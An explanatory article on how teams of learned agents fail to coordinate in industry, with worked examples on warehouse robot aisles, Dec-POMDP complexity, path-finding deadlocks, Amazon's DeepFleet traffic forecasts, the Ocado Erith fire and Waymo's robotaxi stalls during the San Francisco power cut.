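# Teams of learned agents in industry: how coordination fails and how to test for it

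## What a team of learned agents is, and why partial information makes coordination hard

An agent is a system that repeatedly observes part of its surroundings and chooses actions to pursue a goal. A learned agent gets its behaviour from training on data or experience, whereas older automation follows rules that an engineer wrote by hand. Companies have begun to run learned agents in groups that share, for example, a warehouse floor, a radio network, a production line or a codebase. Each agent's actions change what the others can usefully do, but each agent observes only some of what matters to the joint decision, a condition known as partial information. As a result, the group can have a coordination failure, meaning a bad outcome even though every agent works as its designers intended.

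### Two kinds of agent, and how far each is in use

One kind of agent used in industry is the trained policy, a function that takes sensor readings or equipment data and returns a control action, such as a wheel speed, a route, a transmission power or the next job for a machine. Each policy does one narrow task. Engineers usually train it by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical reward.

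The other kind is the language-model agent, a large language model that runs in a loop. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) describe each pass through the loop as three steps in which the model plans how to make progress, acts through its tools, and observes the result. Software around the model turns its text into actions and the results back into text. These agents can exchange messages in ordinary language and take on a new task without retraining.

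Language-model agents are now common in large firms. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people in May and June 2026. Among respondents at organisations with revenue above a billion dollars, 40 percent said their organisation was scaling agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier. The share at smaller organisations was 22 percent. Shares were lower in the functions closest to physical operations. IT departments had the highest, at 12 percent of all respondents. Supply chain and inventory management stood at 5 percent and manufacturing was lowest at 3 percent, according to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*, a trade-press account of the survey.

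But most of these agents work alone. Reid and colleagues consulted insurers, banks, online marketplaces and start-ups, and found that multi-agent coordination by design was "rare" as of mid-2026. The main exception was coding products, in which one agent starts several workers and gives each a sub-task. Some customer-service systems also pass a query from a routing agent to a specialist, but often only one agent is active at a time and it receives the whole conversation, so the agents have little to miscommunicate.

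*Agentic AI in Industry* (Alvanakis Apostolou, Bosch and Holmström Olsson, 2026) reports interviews about software development at twelve companies. At one, agents delegated sub-tasks to each other in production, though people still checked whether the output made sense. A second ran a narrower multi-agent code review, which reportedly cut the time to resolve a bug from days or weeks to hours. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 86 deployed or pilot systems and found that 68 percent ran for at most ten steps before a human stepped in. That survey closed in October 2025 and drew partly on its authors' own networks, so the exact share matters less than the general practice of keeping agents on bounded tasks.

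Trained policies are harder to count. McKinsey's definition of an agent covers only systems built on foundation models (large general-purpose models), which leaves out a policy trained to steer one type of robot. Plants have plenty of automation, but as the trade publication TechTarget points out, engineers usually build it around defined tasks and repeatable workflows, while newer language-model agents mostly route work, check data and recommend actions. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives automated warehouses as its example of a multi-agent system in real use, and calls such settings highly controlled. So teams of learned agents are at an early stage in industry, and much of the evidence about how they fail has to come from simulations and laboratory tests.

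### Two robots at a single-lane aisle

A very small case is enough to show the problem. Two delivery robots reach opposite ends of a warehouse aisle that is wide enough for one. Each can go or wait. Both work for the same warehouse, so they share a single score:

| | Robot B goes | Robot B waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Robot A goes** | −10 (collision) | 1 |
| **Robot A waits** | 1 | 0 |

Neither robot can observe what the other is about to do. Suppose both run the same software, which makes each robot go with probability $p$, independently of the other. Exactly one robot goes with probability $2p(1-p)$, and both go with probability $p^2$. The expected score is therefore

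$$V(p) = 2p(1-p) - 10p^2 = 2p - 12p^2.$$

The slope, $2 - 24p$, reaches zero at $p = 1/12$, where the score is also $1/12$, or about 0.08. This is the best score the shared software can achieve when each robot chooses independently. In 144 encounters, on average, both robots wait 121 times, one passes while the other waits 22 times, and they collide once. Someone watching two robots wait at a free aisle would probably suspect a defect, even though both are running the best policy of this type.

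A convention is a shared rule that picks one of several equally good joint plans, such as having the northbound robot go first. With this rule, the robots score 1 at every encounter, twelve times as much as without it, using the same sensors and motors. Making each robot more cautious would not have achieved this. If the penalty for a collision is $c$ instead of 10, the best probability of going for robots that choose independently is $1/(c+2)$, and their average score is the same number. With $c = 100$, that score drops below 0.01 because the robots wait even more often to avoid the larger penalty, while the convention still gives 1.

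Conventions are fragile because robots trained separately can learn different ones. "Southbound first" would work as well as "northbound first", but a northbound robot that follows "northbound first" will collide with a southbound robot that follows "southbound first", even though either would do perfectly with a partner that follows the same convention.

A convention must also rest on something both robots can observe. Heading qualifies, since each robot knows its own and can infer the other's. The urgency of a load does not qualify if each robot knows only what it is carrying itself. Information that only one robot has is indistinguishable from noise to the other, unless they find a way to share it. For example, if both robots follow the rule "go if your load is urgent", and half of all loads are urgent, independently of each other, then robot A can predict only that robot B will go with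 probability $p = 1/2$. The formula then gives an expected score of −2, which is worse than if both robots waited forever.

Real robots have brakes and can observe the situation again, so the consequences are usually less severe than −10. The gap between the best independent behaviour and the best joint behaviour still exists in real fleets.

### Four ways to coordinate

Engineers have broadly four ways of closing that gap.

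A *central planner* is one program that collects every agent's observations, computes a joint plan and sends each agent its part. At the aisle, it picks the robot that goes. The team then acts as a single agent, and if the data are complete and on time, nothing is left to coordinate. But the whole team depends on one program and one network, and each added agent multiplies the number of joint actions. Twenty robots with five possible moves each have about 95 trillion joint moves at every step, so a planner for a large fleet has to take shortcuts.

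In a *hierarchy*, an upper agent divides the work, and lower agents do their parts and report back. Examples include a zone controller that governs one block of aisles and the coding product that starts workers for sub-tasks. Each level handles a smaller problem than a central planner would. But the upper agent works from summaries, and if these leave out an overlap between two sub-tasks, the workers can undo each other's work without anyone noticing.

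*Messages between peers* let agents coordinate without a superior. Hammond and colleagues observe that agents with the same preferences can coordinate by having one agent announce its action while the rest fit in with it, since the leader has no reason to lie and the followers have no reason to deviate. The agents must attach the same meaning to a message and recognise when there is something to communicate, and the message must arrive. Suppose robot A always announces that it is going and then goes, while robot B takes silence to mean that the aisle is free. If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the announcements gets lost, the expected score is $(1-\varepsilon) - 10\varepsilon = 1 - 11\varepsilon$. If one message in twelve is lost, the expected score is 1/12, the same as with no communication.

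A *convention learned in joint training* lets agents coordinate without messages when they run, which suits tasks where there is no time to communicate. The agents practise together for a common reward until their policies fit each other. For example, one may learn to give way reliably. However, it is hard during training to work out which agent's action earned or lost the reward, a difficulty known as credit assignment. And because nobody wrote the resulting rule down, an engineer can only infer it from the agents' behaviour.

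Most real systems combine central and local control. Designers often plan centrally, computing or training all the policies together in advance, and then let each agent act locally on its own observations. The standard mathematical model of teamwork under partial information describes this arrangement.

### The general problem in symbols

The model is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. In a Markov decision process (MDP) an agent acts step by step, and what happens next depends only on the present state and the action taken. In the partially observable version (POMDP) the agent gets incomplete or noisy observations in place of the state itself. The decentralised version has several agents, each with observations of its own. Bernstein, Givan and colleagues (2002), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, define it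 for two agents as a tuple

$$\langle S, A_1, A_2, P, R, \Omega_1, \Omega_2, O, T, K \rangle$$

with these parts:

- $S$ is a finite set of states, with a starting state $s_0$. For the robots, a state might record both positions and both loads.
- $A_1$ and $A_2$ are the actions open to each agent.
- $P(s, a_1, a_2, s')$ is the probability that the pair of actions $a_1, a_2$ moves the system from state $s$ to state $s'$.
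- $R(s, a_1, a_2, s')$ is the reward for that step. There is one number for the whole team.
- $\Omega_1$ and $\Omega_2$ are the possible observations of each agent, and $O(s, a_1, a_2, s', o_1, o_2)$ is the probability that agent 1 observes $o_1$ while agent 2 observes $o_2$.
- $T$ is the horizon, the number of steps, and $K$ is a target score.

A local policy $\delta_i$ maps agent $i$'s own history of observations to an action. A joint policy $\delta = \langle \delta_1, \delta_2 \rangle$ is a pair of local policies, one per agent, and its value $V^T_\delta(s_0)$ is the team's expected total reward over $T$ steps. The decision problem is whether any joint policy has a value of at least $K$.

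Coordination is hard because each agent chooses its actions from its own history. A single agent with partial information can summarize its history as a belief state, a probability for each possible state of the world, and plan from that. Two agents cannot do this jointly. Agent 1 can form a belief about the world, but its best action also depends on what agent 2 will do, which depends on observations that agent 1 doesn't have. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) describes this as the absence of a common belief state.

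So the search has to cover complete plans that fix in advance what each agent does after every history it might experience. An agent with two actions and two observations faces $2^T - 1$ possible histories over $T$ steps, which gives it $2^{2^T-1}$ possible policies. For five steps, that is about 2.1 billion policies per agent and $4.6 \times 10^{18}$ pairs of policies for two agents. For ten steps, the number of policies per agent has 308 digits.

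### How hard it is, in the worst case

Some methods are better than listing every pair, but Bernstein and colleagues proved a limit on how much they can help. The finite-horizon problem is NEXP-complete, even for two agents, when the horizon is shorter than the number of states. NEXP, or nondeterministic exponential time, is the class of yes/no problems for which a machine that guesses correctly could write down a solution and check it in exponential time. "Complete" means that the problem belongs to the class and is at least as hard as anything else in it. By comparison, the MDP is complete for P, the problems a computer can solve in polynomial time, and the POMDP is complete for PSPACE, the problems it can solve with a polynomial amount of memory.

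The proof turns a known NEXP-complete puzzle into a task for two agents. The puzzle is to decide whether a square board of a given size can be tiled using a given set of tile types and rules about which tiles may lie next to each other. In the team version, the environment picks two squares at random and shows one to each agent, and both agents must name a tile at the same time. The tiles must match if the squares are the same, and must follow the adjacency rules if the squares are neighbours. Neither agent knows which square the other got, so the only way never to lose points is to agree on one legal tiling of the entire board beforehand. The board can be enormous, because its size takes only a few digits to write down. As in the aisle example, but on a larger scale, the agents need a convention that covers every combination of things they might separately observe, and finding one can be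 as hard as any problem in NEXP.

P and NEXP are proven to differ, so no polynomial-time algorithm can solve every Dec-POMDP. If NEXP also differs from EXP (ordinary exponential time), as most researchers believe but nobody has proved, the hardest cases need more than exponential time. Both results hold even if the agents' combined observations always reveal the exact state, because no single agent has all of that information when it acts.

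This is a worst-case result: some instances are intractable, but many others may be easy, and the aisle example takes two lines of algebra. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (Goldman and Zilberstein, 2011) maps classes of the problem whose difficulty ranges from NEXP down to P, for instance for some tasks where the agents' movements and observations do not affect each other and the team only has to reach a goal. The theorem is also about the optimal policy, while a warehouse only needs one that rarely leads to jams. The theorem is therefore a poor explanation of why a robot fleet jams. It does explain why designers rely on approximations, training and hand-made conventions, none of which comes with a general guarantee that the joint behaviour is the best available.

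Communication can remove this difficulty in a special case. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* notes that a channel that makes all observations public turns the decentralised problem back into the centralised one. Goldman and Zilberstein, though, report that adding communication left the worst-case complexity unchanged in every class they studied. The two findings are compatible because the first assumes that agents can share all their observations without using time or other resources. The earlier conference version of the Bernstein paper gives the example of two robots that push a box together and have less time to push when they exchange messages. When messages use up time or other resources, the agents must decide when to send them, and each agent makes that decision with partial information too.

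### Coordination failures, component faults and conflicting aims

Groups of agents also go wrong for reasons that have little to do with coordination. If a robot's brakes fail and it rolls into an occupied aisle, that is a component fault. One part no longer meets its specification, and a technician can find the problem by testing that robot alone. In the one collision in 144 encounters, however, both robots follow their specification, and testing either one alone will reveal no fault.

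Hammond and colleagues classify failures of interaction between agents by the agents' objectives and their designers' intentions. *Miscoordination* means that agents with the same objective fall short of the best joint outcome. *Conflict* means that agents with different objectives reach an outcome that could be better for at least one of them without being worse for any other. *Collusion* means that agents cooperate when they were supposed to compete. They treat failures from plain incompetence or vulnerability separately.

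Their illustration of miscoordination used two language models trained on different driving customs. One followed the American practice of pulling to the right for an emergency vehicle, and the other followed the Indian practice of pulling to the left. The two failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for the base models without that training. Forty scenes is a small sample and the models (versions of GPT-3.5) are old, but the result hardly depends on their quality, because either custom works if everybody follows it.

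The robots in the aisle have conflicting goals if they belong to rival carriers and each scores only for its own passage. Both carriers still want to avoid a collision, but each prefers the convention that lets its own robot through first, and announcing "I am going" becomes a threat. The Dec-POMDP no longer fits because it has one reward for the whole team. As an example of collusion, Hammond and colleagues cite German petrol stations, where the spread of price-setting algorithms coincided with 28 percent higher margins in local markets with two competitors.

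The distinction matters because the remedies differ. If both robots can observe both loads, the urgency problem disappears. Sharing information in this way doesn't settle which rival carrier should yield, and it may make collusion between two pricing algorithms easier. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less of a problem as agents get better at communicating and at modelling each other, except where decisions take a split second or where messages take a lot of resources to send, are slow or are private. That seems likely for language-model agents with time to talk, but the exceptions cover much of the work done by robots and network equipment.

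The categories can also overlap in a single incident. Reid and colleagues stress that one agent's failure can spread or grow when agents interact, and the lost announcement at the aisle is a simple example. The dropped message is a component fault that better radios would make rarer, but the collision also required a rule under which robot B treats silence as permission. An investigation that examines only the radio will leave that rule in place.

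## Warehouse robot fleets: congestion, deadlock and learned traffic forecasts

Robots in a warehouse fleet have to share single-lane aisles thousands of times a day. In Amazon's warehouses, for example, wheeled robots carry shelves of stock to workers or take packages to the right chute. A central coordinator issues the tasks, so the robots don't have to guess what the others will do. But planning for a large fleet requires shortcuts, usually a simplified model of how robots move.

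### The floor as a graph

In that model, the floor is a graph. Each vertex is a place where a robot can stand, and each edge is a permitted move between two places. Getting all the robots to their destinations is called *multi-agent path finding* (MAPF). *Analyzing Planner Design Trade-offs for MAPF under ADG-based Realistic Execution* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard version. Each robot has a start and a goal, and at each time step it either moves to a neighbouring vertex or waits. Two robots collide if they occupy the same vertex or swap places along an edge. A plan is a set of collision-free paths, and its usual measure is the sum of costs, the total number of steps all robots take to reach their goals.

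Warehouse work is continuous, so researchers also study a lifelong version. *Lifelong Scalable Multi-Agent Realistic Testbed and A Comprehensive Study on Design Choices* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the problem in which each robot gets a new goal when it reaches its current one. Researchers then measure throughput, the number of goals reached per step. Both versions normally treat the robot as a "pebble" that moves from cell to cell and has no heading, speed or weight.

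### Four robots in a circle

A deadlock is a state in which every agent in a circle waits for another, so none can move. It can occur when robots A, B, C and D stand in clockwise order on four cells that form a square, and each robot's shortest route leads to the next cell clockwise. If every robot follows the sensible rule of entering a cell only once it is empty, A waits for B, B for C, C for D, and D for A. All four robots work perfectly, and any one of them could drive round the square if it were alone.

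In the standard model, the four robots can escape by all advancing in the same step, since no cell then receives two robots and no pair swaps places. This move requires a joint decision. Priority inheritance with backtracking (PIBT), a hand-written planning algorithm that involves no learning, finds it. PIBT plans one step at a time, starting with the robot that has the highest priority, say A.

1. The planner reserves cell 2 for A. B is standing there and has no move yet, so B temporarily inherits A's priority and the planner deals with it next.
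2. B's best cell is 3, where C is standing. The planner reserves cell 3 for B, and C inherits the priority.
3. C's best cell is 4, so D inherits the priority in turn.
4. D's best cell is 1. A is still there but already has a reservation for cell 2, so the planner can give cell 1 to D.
5. The planner reports a valid result back along the chain from D to A, and all four robots move together.

Backtracking handles chains in which the last robot has nowhere to go. Suppose robot E is at the closed end of a narrow aisle and needs to get out, while robot F, directly in front of it, has higher priority and needs to reach E's cell. The planner reserves E's cell for F and tries to move E. But E can't stay, because its cell is now reserved for F, and it can't move forward, because the two robots would swap places. In the procedure that *Improving LaCAM for Scalable Eventually Optimal Multi-Agent Pathfinding*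 (2023) describes, the planner then returns "invalid" and tries other cells for F. The next best is the cell F already occupies, so both robots stay put.

In PIBT, a robot's priority rises at every step until it reaches its goal and then drops. The priorities of E and F therefore rise together, F stays ahead, and both robots remain stuck indefinitely. *Time-Independent Planning for Multiple Moving Agents* (2020) rules this out for graphs whose shape always lets the highest-priority robot move to any neighbouring cell. Biconnected graphs, which stay connected when any one cell is removed, have this property. An aisle with only one entrance makes the graph fail the biconnectivity condition. PIBT's protection against deadlock therefore depends partly on the floor plan, and adding a dead-end aisle can remove that protection even if the software stays the same.

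Robots can also get stuck in a *livelock*, where they keep moving but make no progress, like two people in a corridor who repeatedly step to the same side. The rising priorities prevent this on a suitable floor. The highest-priority robot eventually reaches its goal and drops to the bottom of the order, as *Loosely Synchronized Rule-Based Planning for Multi-Agent Path Finding with Asynchronous Actions* (2024) explains, so every robot gets a turn at the top. A robot that has arrived may still have to move aside for others, but this matters little in a warehouse where it soon gets a new task.

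Deadlock and livelock need different alarms. An engineer can detect a deadlock by drawing an arrow from each waiting robot to the robot that blocks it and looking for a closed loop. A livelock may produce no such loop, and every robot's speed looks normal, so the alarm has to track whether robots are reaching their goals.

### What real motion does to a plan

The move around the square works only if all four robots leave their cells at the same time. Many warehouse robots must turn on the spot before driving in a new direction, and on a square of four cells every move ends at a corner. If A already faces cell 2 but B has to turn first, B stays in cell 2 during the next step even though the planner has assigned it cell 3. *Scalable Iterative Multi-Agent Path Finding under Turn Constraints* (2026) identifies this as where PIBT's logic fails, because a successful request no longer guarantees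 that the robot will leave its cell in the next step.

The pebble model also leaves out the time robots take to turn. Yan, Li and colleagues measured the effect with SMART, a testbed that runs a path planner's output on thousands of robots in a physics-based simulation. Their simulated robots drove on one-metre cells at up to 0.5 metres per second, accelerated at up to 0.4 metres per second squared and turned at up to 30 degrees per second. Under these limits, a straight run of ten cells takes 21.25 seconds from standstill to standstill. A ten-cell route with five right-angle turns has the same ten steps in the pebble model but takes at least 42.5 seconds, because the robot has to stop, turn for three seconds and speed up again at every corner.

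In the experiments, plans with a lower sum of costs tended to finish sooner, but plans with the same sum of costs often took noticeably different times. When Yan, Li and colleagues predicted average execution time from the sum of costs alone, the predictions were off by 17.8 percent on average. Adding the number of turns as a predictor reduced the error to 7 percent.

They then compared planners that used different models of the robot. Modelling turns reduced the average execution time by 27 to 33 percent compared with the standard model, and also modelling speed and acceleration reduced it by a further 17 to 20 percent. Plans made with the more accurate models could be faster than the standard model's best possible plan even when they were not optimal themselves.

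However, modelling turns reduced the maximum number of robots that the planner could handle within 60 seconds per plan by up to 40 percent. On the warehouse map, adding speed and acceleration brought no significant improvement over modelling turns alone, perhaps because the routes there shared fewer cells. The gains also depend on how fast the robot turns. Thirty degrees per second is slow, and a faster-turning robot would presumably lose less under the simple model. The study tested only one type of robot, with one planner controlling all of them, so it did not cover floors with robots from several makers.

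Delays cause a different kind of loss. SMART converts each plan into an *action dependency graph*, which records the order of each robot's own actions and which robot goes first wherever two paths cross. If A should cross before B, B waits until A has passed. This prevents a late robot from causing a collision, but it spreads the delay to every robot further down the order. If A stalls before the crossing, B has to wait even though the crossing is free. Building slack for delays into the plans did not solve the problem either. Plans with slack performed about the same as others when there were few robots, but clearly worse on crowded floors, where the slack takes up room that other robots need.

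A live fleet also has to keep planning while the robots move. Yan, Zhang and colleagues extended SMART to this case as LSMART, which has to determine when to call the planner again and what to do if it fails to return a valid plan in time. One common fallback keeps the faulty paths and inserts waits until no two robots collide. Yan, Zhang and colleagues warn that this can leave too many robots waiting indefinitely, which can stop traffic across the floor. Many planners also assume that a robot stays at its goal for good. This causes a conflict when two robots have the same destination, as they often do. Sending one of them to a temporary goal avoids the conflict but adds a detour.

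Only two of the seven earlier fleet-management tools they reviewed simulated robots with limits on speed and acceleration, and neither was open source. They conclude that tests that assume pebble motion and perfect communication could systematically overestimate performance, or even lead to qualitatively different conclusions. SMART and LSMART are more realistic than such tests, but they are still simulations, and a working warehouse can differ from them.

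### DeepFleet: learning the traffic from records

An operator with a large fleet can also use past records to learn how its traffic behaves. In August 2025, Amazon Robotics published *DEEPFLEET*, a paper on foundation models for fleets of mobile robots. The models use recent activity on a warehouse floor to forecast what the robots will do next.

Amazon Science's *Amazon builds first foundation model for multirobot coordination*, an article on the company's research site, gives two reasons for training a model to forecast traffic, even though Amazon wrote the software that steers the robots and could simulate it. Simulating a couple of thousand robots faster than real time takes too much computing power, because the fleet already uses all the available computation to improve its plans. The company also hopes that forecasting will teach a model enough about traffic to be useful for other tasks,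 much as predicting the next word prepares a language model for many uses.

The paper describes the floor as a graph with directed edges, which can represent one-way aisles. At each moment a robot has a position, a heading, a goal and a load status. It can drive forward, turn, load or unload, or wait. The training data came from production records of two kinds of floor, one for storing shelves and one for sorting packages. Amazon Robotics built four models that differ mainly in what they take as input and what they predict:

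- The *robot-centric* model handles one robot at a time. Its input covers that robot's last five states and actions, the 30 nearest robots, the 100 nearest floor locations and the 100 nearest objects, and its output is the robot's next action.
- The *robot-floor* model also predicts each robot's next action, but it combines the robot's history with a snapshot of the entire floor.
- The *image-floor* model treats the floor as a picture in which each cell is a pixel. It predicts the next picture from the last 60 seconds, as a video model would.
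- The *graph-floor* model works on the graph itself. It passes information between connected locations and predicts both actions and states.

Amazon Robotics tested the models on 7 days of records from 7 warehouse floors, which it had kept out of the training data. Each model forecast 60 seconds ahead by repeatedly feeding its own predictions back in as input. The table gives the results, and lower is better for every error.

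| Model | Parameters | Training data (robot-hours) | Position error (metres) | State error | Timing error | Congestion delay error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot-centric | 97 million | about 5 million | 8.68 | 0.11 | 14.91 | 3.40% |
| Robot-floor | 840 million | about 700,000 | 16.11 | 0.23 | 6.53 | 9.60% |
| Image-floor | 900 million | about 3 million | 25.02 | 1.58 | 48.29 | 186.56% |
| Graph-floor | 13 million | about 2 million | 10.75 | 0.75 | 21.35 | 14.22% |

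The first three errors use dynamic time warping, which stretches or compresses the forecast in time to fit the real trajectory as closely as possible, then measures the remaining difference. A forecast with the right route but slightly wrong timing therefore scores well on position. The timing column covers when robots load and unload.

### Why the local models did better

The robot-centric model performed best on every measure except timing, with about a ninth of the image-floor model's parameters. Amazon Robotics attributes this partly to the way robots hold up their immediate neighbours, which spreads the effects of a jam across the floor from robot to robot. A model can therefore build up the overall picture from many local interactions. A model that draws on the whole floor for each robot's forecast uses much of its capacity on locations that don't affect that robot in the next second.

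The model that treated the warehouse floor as an image also lost detail about where robots were. Its convolutional layers, the standard technique for recognising objects in images, condensed each block of eight by eight cells into one summary. This works for identifying a cat, which covers many pixels, but a robot was only one pixel, and a shift of one cell decides whether an aisle is free or blocked. Later layers restored some of the detail, but the forecasts still showed robots jumping large distances from one second to the next.

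How each model moves its forecast forward in time probably matters too. The robot-centric model chooses from a short list of legal actions, and a separate program then carries them out one robot at a time. Each robot reserves the cells it needs and waits if another robot has already reserved one of them, so a hand-written rule produces some of the realistic queueing. The image-floor model predicts how far each robot moves, so it can predict moves that no robot could make.

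The experiment can't separate these explanations, because the four models also differ in size, training data and how they represent time. The paper says direct comparison is difficult. A local view alone doesn't explain the ranking, since the robot-floor model took in the whole floor and still had the second-lowest congestion error. The two models with the lowest congestion error both predict actions, which fits the paper's conclusion that predicting the next action works better than predicting the next state of the floor. The experiment provides strong evidence against the image-floor design but weaker evidence for local views in general.

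### Measuring congestion

Of the four error columns, the last is closest to what a warehouse manager needs to know. It starts from the share of travel time that robots lose because others are in the way:

$$D = \frac{t_{\text{total}} - t_{\text{free flow}}}{t_{\text{total}}}$$

Here $t_{\text{total}}$ is the actual travel time, and $t_{\text{free flow}}$ is the time the same trips would take if robots could pass through each other. If a trip takes 125 seconds but would take 100 seconds unhindered, the delay share is 25/125, or 20 percent. The congestion delay error is the relative difference between the forecast share and the actual one. In this example, an error of 3.4 percent puts the forecast between 19.3 and 20.7 percent, and the graph-floor model's error of 14.2 percent puts it between 17.2 and 22.8 percent. The image-floor model's error is almost twice the actual delay share.

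A model with a low congestion error can still make quite large errors about individual robots. The robot-centric model's position predictions were off by 8.68 metres on average, even after the time adjustment. It may therefore be accurate enough to warn that one part of the floor will be slow in the next minute, but not to decide which of two robots should enter an aisle first. The scores are also averages over a week of operation, with no separate score for deadlocks, so a model could score well and miss the rare jam that stops a floor.

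The paper measures how well models forecast traffic, but none of its experiments used the forecasts to route robots. Routing is harder to evaluate because acting on a forecast changes the traffic. If a model forecasts congestion in aisle 5 and the coordinator sends every robot through aisle 6, the jam forms in aisle 6, and the training data may contain nothing similar. A test of routing would have to compare travel times, throughput and the number of jams with and without the forecasts, either on comparable floors or on the same floor in alternating periods.

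### Amazon's claim of shorter travel times

Amazon announced its DeepFleet model in June 2025, along with the deployment of its millionth robot, and said the model would improve the fleet's travel time by 10 percent. The announcement gives no baseline, test period or method of measurement.

The company's later accounts leave it unclear how much DeepFleet was being used. The August paper describes DeepFleet's warehouse applications as still under development. Amazon Science says DeepFleet can already help assign tasks and route robots around congestion, and that it makes robot deployments 10 percent more efficient. But the same article says the team will first use the models to predict congestion, and that assigning robots to tasks is a longer-term goal. An early version may already have been in use while the research team worked on better ones, but neither text says so.

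The delay formula gives a rough idea of how large the claimed effect is. If the delay share is 20 percent, a 125-second trip consists of 100 seconds of unhindered travel and 25 seconds of delay. To shorten that trip by 10 percent, to 112.5 seconds, better traffic flow alone would have to halve the delay. If the delay share is below 10 percent, better traffic flow alone can't produce the saving. Giving each task to a nearer robot could also shorten trips, so the claim isn't implausible. But Amazon's accounts of DeepFleet don't give the actual delay share, so the figure is hard to judge.

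Later sources add little. An undated product page from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, repeats the 10 percent figure. *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna, Amazon’s latest robotics and AI technology* (Greenawalt, 2025) presents Blue Jay, a system that coordinates several robotic arms, as building on advances such as DeepFleet. A February 2026 update to that article states that Amazon no longer uses Blue Jay in its operations but gives no reason, so it is little evidence for or against DeepFleet. Infobae's news article *Amazon superó el millón de robots en sus depósitos* (October 2026) still attributes the 10 percent to Amazon. The figure remains a company's claim about its own product, whereas the forecasting results come with a description of how they were tested.

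### The fire at Erith

Most coordination failures in a warehouse only cause delays, but collisions can do far more damage. On 16 July 2021, a fire broke out at a warehouse in Erith, south-east London, where the online grocery company Ocado uses robots to fulfil orders. Ten days later, Ocado Group's *Statement regarding incident at Erith Customer Fulfilment Centre* (2021) attributed the fire to a collision between three robots on the grid where they operate.

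According to London Fire Brigade's *Warehouse fire* (2021), around 800 staff left the building before firefighters arrived, and there were no reports of injuries. The brigade sent fifteen fire engines and around 100 firefighters. The fire was under control by 02:17, more than thirteen hours after the call at 12:42. Ocado Group said that the fire had damaged less than 1 percent of the grid and that the site had been operating again since 18 July, but it expected to need some weeks to restore normal service.

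The fire brigade issued its statement a day after the fire, while the cause was still under investigation. Neither statement explains why the three robots collided, and neither mentions machine learning. A broken part on one robot, a late command or a mistake in the joint plan could each have caused the collision, and only the last would clearly be a coordination failure. The Erith fire is therefore not evidence that learned agents failed to coordinate, but it does show that a collision between three robots can force 800 people to evacuate a building.

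## Identical agents that react alike: robotaxis in a power cut and a flooded job queue

Warehouse robots jam because they get in each other's way. A fleet can also fail because its members all react to one event in the same way and overload something they share. This is a correlated failure, in which many agents fail together because they share a model, a trigger or a dependency. A well-documented case involved the driverless taxis of Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent, Alphabet.

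### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to almost a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where every car stops and drivers take turns crossing. Sometimes a car also requests confirmation from a remote human assistant that it is safe to proceed, and waits for the answer. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company introduced these checks as a precaution during its early deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages.

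Waymo (2026) described the day in a filing to the state's Public Utilities Commission. The first signals failed at about noon, and for several hours the cars crossed the affected junctions without notable trouble. At about 5 pm, requests rose well above their usual level and the assistants took longer to answer. Some cars stayed stopped at junctions that were already congested. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm.

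The filing counts 829 Waymo vehicles in the affected area between noon and 11 pm, and 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. In over 96 percent of these stops, the car then drove on by itself. The stops include some in ordinary traffic, so their number doesn't show how many cars were waiting for an assistant. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reported more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis in its summary of a public hearing in March 2026, but it seems to have mistaken the number of stops for the number of cars.

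SFCTA reported that people had to retrieve Waymo cars by hand in at least 63 instances, and that at least three cars got in the way of emergency services. Cars delayed one ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had started the outage. The Voice of San Francisco reported from the same hearing that city dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and once spent 53 minutes on hold. Waymo attributed the slow hotline to the surge in requests from its cars, so the overload had spread from one group of staff to another.

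Yet the same fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. A test of one car at one dark junction would probably have found nothing wrong. Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed, and called the event an "operational management failure".

A queue can work well for hours, then back up within minutes and stay backed up after the surge in requests ends. Suppose the assistants can answer 60 requests a minute. At 55 requests a minute, waits are short. At 70, the backlog grows by ten cars a minute, so after half an hour 300 cars are waiting and the newest faces a five-minute wait. If requests then drop back to 55 a minute, the assistants need another hour to clear the backlog.

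The order in which assistants answer the cars' requests also matters. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith noted that some robotaxis were blocking others. If an assistant clears a car in the second row, it still can't move until a colleague clears the car in front. Smith speculated that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests could cause longer delays than the staff shortage alone.

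Waymo has since added an alert that goes off when requests about dark traffic lights suddenly increase, and a way to mark a region as blacked out so that the cars there send fewer requests. At the hearing it also described more training for hotline staff and a system for ranking urgent problems. The alert and the regional marking are specific to dark traffic lights and might not help if another event stopped the cars.

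### Ten cars and one cause

Operators can run a large fleet with few assistants because cars normally need help at different times. Take ten cars that each need help with probability 1 percent at a given moment, independently of each other. The probability that three or more need it at once is

$$1 - \sum_{k=0}^{2} \binom{10}{k}\, 0.01^k\, 0.99^{10-k} \approx 0.000114,$$

or about 1 in 8,800. Two assistants are almost always enough.

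Now suppose that every request comes from a single cause, such as a power cut, which still has a probability of 1 percent. Each car needs help as often as before, and the average number of requests is still 0.1. But all ten cars need help together 1 time in 100, and eight of them have to wait because there are only two assistants. If the cars were independent, all ten would need help at once 1 time in 100 billion billion. Records of single cars, or of the average load, look the same in both cases.

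Even an unlikely shared cause can account for most of the risk that several cars need help at once. Suppose each car has a 0.9 percent chance of needing help independently, and there is a 0.1 percent chance of an event that makes all ten need it. Each car still needs help about 1 percent of the time, but the chance that three or more need it at once is now about 1 in 920, and in most of those cases all ten do.

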